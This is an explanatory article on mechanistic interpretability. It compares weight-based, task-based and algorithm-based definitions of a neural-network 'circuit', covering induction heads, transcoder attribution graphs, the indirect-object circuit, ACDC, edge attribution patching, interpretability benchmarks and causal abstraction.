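- The query-key (QK) circuit determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. If x is the current token's list of numbers and y is an earlier token's, the score is xᵀW_QᵀW_K y. The head turns these scores into proportions that add up to 1.
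- The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from a token it attends to. It multiplies that token's list by W_O W_V and adds the result to the current token's residual stream.

In a one-layer model, these weights can be multiplied out into two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One shows which tokens attend to which, and the other shows how attending to a token changes the prediction of the next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues could find patterns by looking up large entries. In the pattern "keep … in mind", for example, the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and makes "mind" more likely.

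The tables also help predict the model's mistakes. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The words a head promotes depend only on the token it attends to, so it can't match "mind" with "in" and "bay" with "at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors, which would be puzzling from the model's outputs alone. This is good evidence that reading weights is useful, because the researchers didn't have to choose "keep" phrases as a task beforehand.

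In a model with more than one layer, an earlier attention head can change a later head's queries, its keys, or the values it copies. Elhage and colleagues measured all three kinds of composition from the weights of a two-layer model. They found strong composition only between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. It changed the second-layer heads' keys, and so affected which tokens those heads attended to.

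This connection forms an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", where the natural next word is "Sally":

1. At "Sally", the first-layer head attends to the previous token and records in the residual stream that it was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the second-layer head looks for an earlier token that came just after "Aunt". It finds "Sally".
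3. The second-layer head copies "Sally" into the prediction.

A single layer can't do this, because the second-layer head needs the record that the first-layer head leaves. Elhage and colleagues tested their account on random tokens repeated in the same order, which can't be predicted from ordinary knowledge of language. The second-layer heads still attended to the right places. As expected, the QK weights also favoured matching tokens, and the OV weights favoured copying. This result was not guaranteed, because the team had picked these heads for their strong connection to the first layer, and a strong connection need not be one that matches identical tokens.

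Elhage and colleagues found a strong connection in the weights and then worked out what it was for, an order that fits the weight-based definition well. They also reported that large models form many induction heads with the same basic construction, which they studied further with others in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). But MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and the researchers had little success finding interpretable neurons in them.

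### Learning the features first

The reply to the superposition objection is to look for the features first and then trace circuits between them. The 2020 definition already allowed this, because a node could be a direction. Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton used to find the missing curve features, are one way to find suitable directions. They build on decades of work on sparse coding. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers had used them to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

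A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. If we find features before and after an MLP, the MLP's polysemantic neurons still lie between them. The effect of one feature on another depends on which other features are active, because each neuron applies a non-linear function to the combined input from all the active features.

A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP itself. It takes the same input and tries to produce the same output, but it has far more hidden units than the MLP has neurons, and training keeps most of them at zero for any given token. These hidden units are the features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, the calculation is:

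features: a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

estimated MLP output: ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream, W_enc holds the weights that read from it, and W_dec holds the weights that write to the MLP outputs. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimated and real outputs, plus a penalty for having many active features.

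The team trained transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on each token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Replacing the small model's MLPs with its transcoder gives a "replacement model", whose most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts. The test was fairly demanding because the prompts excluded cases where the original model was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident.

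### Building an attribution graph

Because the replacement model matches the original only half the time, Ameisen and colleagues correct it for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate, and add these differences to the replacement model as error terms. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their recorded values. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.

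With those values fixed, each feature's effect on the input to a later feature is linear. The team can therefore draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the total weight of all the direct routes between the two. For example, a source with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the target. Adding up all the incoming edges gives the target's input before JumpReLU.

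Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and causes a 20 per cent reduction in the share of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group features by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The model was writing an acronym, so only the word's first letter mattered, and the team treated the three features as one.

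### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might identify Texas as the state and then retrieve its capital, or it might use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph contains both a two-step route to "Austin" and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then activate features that favour saying "Austin". The shortcut consists of direct positive edges from the Dallas features to the Austin ones.

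This is a graph of the corrected replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They inhibited each group by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value:

- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened those for naming a capital but hardly affected the Texas features.
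- Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model give an answer that was not a capital.

The researchers also ran a prompt about Oakland to find features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why the answer changed to California's capital. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state also worked in some cases, but sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

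To intervene on a cross-layer feature, Lindsey and colleagues have to hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Some effects before that layer therefore agree with the graph automatically, which makes them weaker evidence than they look, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

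Error terms are one reason for failure. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which Haiku refused a malware request that used scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace the source of the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

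Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to the token it came from. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph showed that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but omitted the step that matched the second "Aunt" with the first. The method therefore misses the most important part of the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues had explained from the weights about three years earlier. It also fails on multiple-choice questions, where the model's choice of answer depends on attention.

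A third difficulty, which matters more for the definition itself, is that the features in an attribution graph belong to a transcoder, which may produce the right activations in a different way from the original network. Under the 2020 definition, the edges are weights in the original network. In an analogy prompt about capitals and countries, separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model builds up the signal step by step. In more general tests, changing activations in both the corrected replacement model and the original had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew from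 layer to layer.

The features may also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct the model more accurately, tended to have even narrower features. Grouping features by hand helps, but the nodes of the final diagram then depend partly on the researcher's question. Lindsey and colleagues revive the comparison between features and cells, but warn against taking it too literally because cells are well defined and features are not. A circuit defined in terms of features is therefore not well defined either.

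### Developments since 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website that also hosts interactive graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents another library, for training cross-layer transcoders on a larger scale.

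Several papers extend the method to new kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a separate transcoder for each layer of models that process both images and text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Its graphs show influence shifting from the text part of the model to the image part as the picture forms. In one experiment, the researchers tried to correct a model's preference for a particular colour. Features chosen from the graph corrected it more often, and destroyed the pictured object less often, than features chosen because they were active together. However, the features chosen from the graph still destroyed a third of the objects on one model.

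Other work changes what the graph is meant to explain. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) maps only the differences between a base model and a version trained to reason. In its graphs, the new features interact through the base model's own computation. In a case study of the word "Wait", which the reasoning model produces when it backtracks, the largest contributions came from new features that directly promote backtracking words. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses graphs from cross-layer transcoders to investigate linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a model's activations.

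The manual grouping of features is also becoming easier to automate. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to do the grouping and reports useful results on 15 reference graphs from a single model. The method ignores each feature's layer and token. It also ignores the edges, which represent how features influence one another, although the weight-based definition treats both features and edges as parts of a circuit.

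### One prompt or many

An attribution graph describes how a model reached one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues contrast this with finding the circuit behind a model's performance on a whole task. The Dallas graph does not show how Haiku finds capitals in general, or even whether it takes the two-step route for every city in Texas. Each edge depends on how active the source feature was and where the model attended, so a different prompt gives a different graph.

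The weights, by contrast, stay the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also calculated virtual weights between features, leaving out the effects of attention. Most of these were hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Such a weight has no effect, and the team calls it interference.

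One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × average(a_s a_t) / average(a_t)

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target, and the averages are over many inputs. This removed many unrelated connections from the list of the strongest. But it also made some tiny weights look important, and it handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, and the adjusted weight is zero.

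The clearest results came from addition. In the graph for 36 + 59, one set of features computes that the answer ends in 5, another computes its rough size, and together they give 95. To see whether this generalised, Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between the remaining features made sense. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. These weights don't depend on the prompt, but the team made them readable by using addition to decide which features to include.

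## The view that a circuit is whatever performs a task

Ameisen and colleagues used addition to filter features, whereas under the task definition, the task determines what counts as a circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls a circuit a subgraph "responsible for some behavior" of the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) more strictly defines the circuit for a task as the smallest subgraph that behaves as the whole model does on that task.

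Researchers therefore have to specify the task before they look inside the model. Hanna and colleagues define a task as a set of input pairs and a score. In a task about subject–verb agreement, the clean input might be "The keys on the cabinet", the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet", and the score the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". The two inputs differ only in whether the subject is plural, so swapping activations between them identifies the part of the computation that depends on that difference. The circuit tends to exclude computation that is the same for both inputs, such as predicting that a verb should come next.

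Neel Nanda has defined circuits in both ways. In his glossary, he describes a circuit as the weights and non-linearities that turn earlier features into later ones, which is close to the weight-based definition. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said he meant "some subpart of a model's parameters and cognition that is doing some specific task". His example was the part of a model that takes the tokens spelling "Eiffel Tower" and produces a feature for the Eiffel Tower. Part of the model performs this task, and the result is an internal feature, whereas subject-verb agreement is a behaviour of the whole model. In the glossary, Nanda treats circuits that run from the model's input to its output as a special case, which he calls "end-to-end". The induction circuit is end-to-end, but the curve circuits are not, because they end in a neuron.

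Researchers who define circuits by task mostly study end-to-end circuits. In their course notes *Circuit Discovery*, Yao and Prakash (2024) date this interest to 2022 and say that earlier work had mainly investigated particular features or neurons.

### Reasons to start from a task

The task definition of a circuit starts with a behaviour that someone wants to explain. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers have worked out how some small models handle every input of the kind they were trained on, but that nobody could yet do this for a language model. Choosing a narrow task makes the problem manageable and gives a better chance of isolating one algorithm, since a vaguely described behaviour may involve several circuits. A task covers more than an attribution graph, which explains a single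 prompt, but less than the virtual weights between features, which apply to every prompt but are mostly unreadable.

Defining a circuit by its task also lets us test a proposed circuit. We can ablate everything outside it and check whether the model's score on the task stays about the same. If it does, the circuit is faithful. Hanna and colleagues say that faithfulness justifies studying the circuit in place of the model, because an unfaithful circuit could lead us to the wrong conclusions. Under the definition in *Zoom In*, by contrast, any subgraph counts as a circuit, and the researcher has to argue separately that it is interesting.

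Another advantage of this view is that we don't have to settle what a feature is. The nodes can be attention heads and MLPs, which we can list from the model's architecture. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their definition coarser than that of Olah and colleagues, whose nodes are features. They still traced a circuit in 2022, well before sparse autoencoders and transcoders were in wide use. However, a single head may do several unrelated things, and we can't tell what they are from its name.

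A task refers only to inputs and outputs, so researchers can give the same task to models with different weights. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, applied one definition of a circuit to five language models and ten tasks. To compare models under the weight-based definition, we would first have to match the features of one model with those of another. Two models may still perform the same task differently, as the exclusive-or networks do.

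The approach can also be applied to fairly large models. Yao and Prakash describe a study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 attention heads. The researchers looked for heads that directly affect which letter the model chooses in answer to a multiple-choice question. They found that 45 of the 5,120 heads explained 80 per cent of the scores for the answer letters. Some of these heads attended from the end of the prompt to the correct letter, the kind of step that attribution graphs leave unexplained. The researchers also complained that most work of this type identifies the components behind a behaviour without studying the information that passes through them.

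### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues found the best-known task circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated many such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and items.

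Their score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw number the model assigns to each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the score averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3 per cent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since the ratio of the two probabilities is e^3.56. As Nanda notes, this score doesn't measure whether the model ranks a word such as "the" above both names. The circuit therefore explains why the model prefers one name to the other, but not why it predicts a name at all.

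A simple procedure is enough to get the right answer:

1. Find all the names that have appeared so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears twice.
3. Output the remaining name.

Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads of seven types carry out this procedure. In the table, "to" is the last word of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

| Type of head | Attends from | Attends to | Contribution |
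|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | Copies the name into the prediction |
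| Negative name mover | "to" | "Mary" | Makes the name less likely |
| Backup name mover | "to" | Varies | Takes over when the name movers are missing |

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. For each head, they took its output on a matching sentence with three different, unrelated names and substituted it into the original run, letting the change affect the logits only through direct routes from that head. They call this path patching. In ordinary activation patching, the change also affects later heads, so we can't tell whether a head writes the answer itself or passes information to another head that does.

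Patching three heads in this way sharply lowered the score. These heads attended mainly to the correct name, and further tests showed that they copy names in general. When the researchers fed a name through the OV weights of one of these heads, that name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers. They then used path patching to find four heads that influence where the name movers attend, which they called S-inhibition heads, and repeated the process to find the heads that those four depend on.

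The S-inhibition heads pass on which name appeared twice and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the effects of the two by changing one at a time. Giving the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads the wrong position lowered the score by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had an effect less than 8 per cent as large. So these earlier heads mainly send the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself.

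Here, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output in an unusual way, as a sign that "John" is a repeat and a clue to where it first appeared. In the "Aunt Sally" example, an induction head predicted what had followed the previous "Aunt". Doing the same after the second "John" would mean predicting "went", which would not help. The induction heads still continue repeated sequences of random tokens, so their role depends on the task. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode the position of the first "John".

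Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers at once. The score fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads started copying the correct name. The researchers selected eight of these heads. Four had behaved much like name movers all along, but the others had been doing different things, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. The researchers suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns to work without them. The redundancy is a problem for defining a circuit as the parts a task needs, because the model can still do the task without the heads that normally supply the answer.

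The 26 heads also cannot perform the task by themselves. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs in place throughout. The model still performed well after they removed any one MLP beyond the first layer, but removing all of them together made it unable to do the task.

The account helped the researchers find prompts on which the model makes mistakes, which is some evidence for it. If the model identifies the wrong name by detecting that it appears twice, then repeating the correct name should cause errors. The researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought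 of these prompts without knowing about the circuit.

Researchers still use the task to test new methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong. The model's accuracy in that study was 79.7 per cent, well below the 99.3 per cent given above, which measures only how often the model ranks "Mary" above "John".

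### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues needed a way to run it by itself. They replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. This preserves the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name appears twice. If M is the whole model and C is the circuit, F(M) and F(C) are their average logit differences. The notation C∖K means the circuit with a set of nodes K removed. The three tests are:

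- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so the circuit does about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of nodes in the circuit, so the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every node v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other nodes in the circuit for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. In other words, each node has to matter in at least one context.

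Completeness and minimality are easier to follow in a model with a spare part. Suppose a model has two parts, A and B, and either of them can do the task:

| Parts left in place | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, since it scores 1 just as the model does. But it is incomplete, because if we remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 while B keeps the model's score at 1. A circuit containing both A and B passes this test. It is also minimal, even though removing A while B is present changes nothing. Once B is removed, removing A takes the score from 1 to 0, and the same is true with A and B swapped.

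The indirect-object circuit did well on faithfulness, scoring within 0.46 of the model's 3.56 and so recovering 87 per cent of the model's performance. Every head also mattered in some context, but this was a weak test because some heads counted with an effect of only about 1 per cent of the full score.

The results for completeness were mixed. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the team sampled them in three ways. When they removed random subsets, or all the heads of one type, the circuit and the model behaved similarly. But when they built up K one node at a time to make the difference between the circuit and the model as large as possible, it reached as much as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score. With those nodes removed, the model could do something that the circuit could not, or the reverse. Most of these sets mixed heads of different types,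 and Wang and colleagues could not explain their large effect.

The researchers also tested a simpler circuit without the backup or negative name movers. It came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit. If we judged by faithfulness alone, we would choose the simpler circuit and never learn about the backup heads. The completeness test distinguished the two circuits when the team removed random sets of heads or whole types of head, but searching one node at a time found equally serious failures in both.

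Later researchers have relied mainly on faithfulness, which is much cheaper to measure. Hanna and colleagues put it on a common scale for different tasks:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's score, b is the model's score on clean inputs and b′ is its score on corrupted ones. If the model scores 4 on clean inputs and 0 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 3.4 has a faithfulness of 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aim for a faithfulness of at least 0.85 with 1 to 2 per cent of the model's edges. They consider completeness desirable but hard to test, partly because it is unclear which ablations would be sensible.

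### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Wang and colleagues did much of their work by hand. Conmy and colleagues reviewed several such studies and found that the researchers had all followed roughly the same three steps. They chose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a score, then decided what the nodes of the graph would be, and then repeatedly patched activations to remove the parts of the graph that the behaviour didn't depend on. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

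ACDC measures how much a circuit's predictions differ from the model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. It works as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Begin at the output and work back towards the input, considering each node in turn.
3. For each edge into that node, temporarily replace what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted input, and measure the KL divergence again.
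4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.10. Removing one edge would raise it to 0.12, an increase of 0.02, so the algorithm removes that edge. Removing a second would raise it from 0.12 to 0.20, an increase of 0.08, so the algorithm keeps that one. Removing a third would raise it from 0.12 to 0.16, an increase of 0.04, so the algorithm removes it. A higher threshold would give a smaller circuit. Because the algorithm checks only the latest increase, many small increases can add up. Each decision also depends on which edges the algorithm has already removed, and Conmy and colleagues found in one experiment that changing the order in which edges were tested affected the result.

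Researchers tested ACDC on circuits already found by hand. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit from earlier work, and they included all five types of component described there.

On the indirect-object task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its score. These heads lower the score, so removing them looks like an improvement. The KL divergence penalizes any change in the predictions, but even with it ACDC recovered the negative heads only at very low thresholds. Conmy and colleagues found the algorithm very sensitive to its settings and to the choice of score. They also warn against treating handmade circuits, such as their 1,041-edge version of the indirect-object circuit, as correct answers, because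 they think such circuits probably include some unnecessary edges and leave out some important ones.

Conmy and colleagues say that the researcher has found a circuit when ACDC finishes, although nobody yet knows what its components do. The researcher can then form hypotheses about the function of each node. Under the task definition, therefore, we can have a circuit without understanding it. The same is true under the weight-based definition, although its nodes are supposed to be features that we can already interpret.

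### Edge attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Larger models have more edges and also take longer to run. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Nanda proposed in 2023, instead estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. A forward pass runs the model on an input, and a backward pass calculates gradients. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimate is:

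score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted inputs, L is a loss (a score for which lower is better) and ∇ᵥL is the rate at which L changes with the input to v. Like the scores that Hamblin and colleagues gave to kernels, this estimate is exact only if the relationship is a straight line.

The loss is often not a linear function of the activation. Suppose the loss is ReLU(1 − z) for a single activation z, where z = 2 on the clean input and z = 0 on the corrupted input. Patching in the corrupted value raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the gradient at z = 2 is 0, so edge attribution patching (EAP) gives the edge a score of 0.

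To address this problem, Hanna and colleagues developed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. With five points, the activation in the example takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is −1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so it averages −0.4. Multiplying by the change in activation, 0 − 2 = −2, gives a score of 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1. In a real model, the method blends the representations of the two input texts and computes the activations from the blend. Hanna and colleagues also used five points, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP in theory, but it still needs far less computation than patching each edge.

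Even a poor estimate of individual effects can produce a useful list of edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that EAP's estimates correlated only weakly with the real effects of patching, with an R² of 0.27, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in those effects. EAP also tended to overestimate the effects by a factor of about two. It still recovered most of the components in circuits that researchers had identified by hand.

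Hanna and colleagues doubted that recovering the right components was a good enough test, so they measured the faithfulness of circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on all of them. The difference was largest for subject–verb agreement and for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds". For subject–verb agreement, the EAP circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. One reason was that EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low, and a circuit is unfaithful without that edge even if it includes nearly all the right heads.

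On the indirect-object task, however, real patching was clearly better. Its circuits soon passed 0.8 in faithfulness, while those from EAP and EAP-IG with the logit difference levelled off at about 0.6. On the category task, EAP-IG with the KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit, which real patching did not. Hanna and colleagues treat this result with caution because EAP-IG may have achieved it by leaving out heads that reduce the model's performance, which can make a circuit score well while giving a less accurate picture of the model.

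Researchers still use EAP-IG as a practical tool. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to find circuits in a study of editing the facts a model has learned, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) does so in a study of why models express too much confidence in their answers. Both papers give the same reason for using it, that patching every edge takes too much compute and plain gradients are unreliable.

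### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These methods were hard to compare while each paper used its own tasks and scores. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, introduced common tests. One track tests how well methods find the circuit that performs a task, and the other tests how well they locate a particular variable in the model's activations.

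Attribution methods, such as EAP-IG, and mask optimisation were the best at finding circuits. Mask optimisation assigns each component a number between 0, which removes it, and 1, which keeps it. Training adjusts these numbers, but not the model's weights, to keep performance high and the circuit small. In the other track, sparse autoencoders were no better at isolating variables than the ordinary dimensions of the model's activations. This supports researchers who prefer a definition of a circuit that doesn't depend on a method for finding features, although better methods may change the result.

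*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Entrants in the circuit track submitted either several circuits of different sizes or an importance score for every component. The organisers plotted faithfulness against circuit size and ranked entries by the area under the curve. Combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose measured effects were unstable. This scoring rewards a good ranking of components and doesn't require a cutoff for which ones belong to the circuit. It is a sensible way to compare methods, but it departs from the idea of a single smallest faithful subgraph.

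All these methods depend on corrupted inputs, which researchers have to design for each task and which can affect the circuit they find. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to do without them. They write several paraphrases of each prompt, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for each paraphrase, and average the gradients so that effects due only to wording tend to cancel out. Then, for the attention heads in each layer, and separately for the MLP, they find the few directions that account for 95 per cent of the squared size of the gradients across prompts. A head ranks highly if it contributes a lot to these directions and its layer's gradients are consistent from one prompt to the next.

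Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of the EAP family on twelve tasks in two small models. On the indirect-object task, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. Zhang and colleagues still need corrupted inputs to evaluate the circuits, however. They corrupt the components inside the circuit and measure how quickly performance changes, which shows whether the model depends on those components. Testing faithfulness instead requires corrupting everything outside the circuit to see whether the circuit alone is enough. The two tests can give different results, as with the backup name movers.

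### Training models to have smaller circuits

Even a faithful task circuit can be hard to understand, because each component of an ordinary transformer connects to many others. To make circuits easier to understand, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

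They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they used mask optimisation to find the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when they fixed all the others at their average activations. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit uses two neurons in the first MLP, one that responds to any quotation mark and one that distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction. The circuit still performs the task when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they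 remove the circuit's few connections.

This circuit fits both definitions. The researchers found it by searching for whatever performs a task, but its nodes also have clear meanings. The researchers could follow the procedure through the weights, much as Olah and colleagues did with curve detectors. The circuit does not show that ordinary models contain equally simple ones, since the researchers changed how the network was trained to get it. Sparse models also need much more computation to reach the same ability as ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues have begun training connections between the two kinds of model, hoping to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones, but they describe these results as preliminary.

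## The view that a circuit is defined by its algorithm

Supporters of the algorithm definition can argue that the task definition is too coarse, because it groups the two exclusive-or networks together even though they follow different procedures. They can also argue that the weight-based definition, read strictly, is too fine, because it separates networks that differ only in the scale of their weights.

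Knowing the procedure also helps us predict what a network will do on new inputs. For example, the two procedures explain why the exclusive-or networks disagree when x and y are both 0.5. Nobody could have predicted this disagreement from the networks' outputs on the original four inputs.

This definition is hard to apply because we can't point to an algorithm in a network as we can to a neuron. Someone has to propose an algorithm, and we then need a way to decide whether the network carries it out.

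### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a formal test. They present it as a theory of when an interpretation is faithful to a network, rather than as a definition of "circuit", but it is the test that the algorithm definition needs. They describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The low-level model L has the network's neurons as its variables, and the high-level model H has the steps of the algorithm. For Network 1, H could be:

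- C = x + y (the count)
- B = 1 if x and y are both 1, and 0 otherwise
- output = C − 2B

Two maps connect the models. The map τ translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. The map ω translates an intervention on the network, such as fixing a neuron's value, into an intervention on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers:

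τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Here Lᵢ is the network with the intervention in place, and "Solve" means running a model and recording the value of every variable. So we must get the same answer whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

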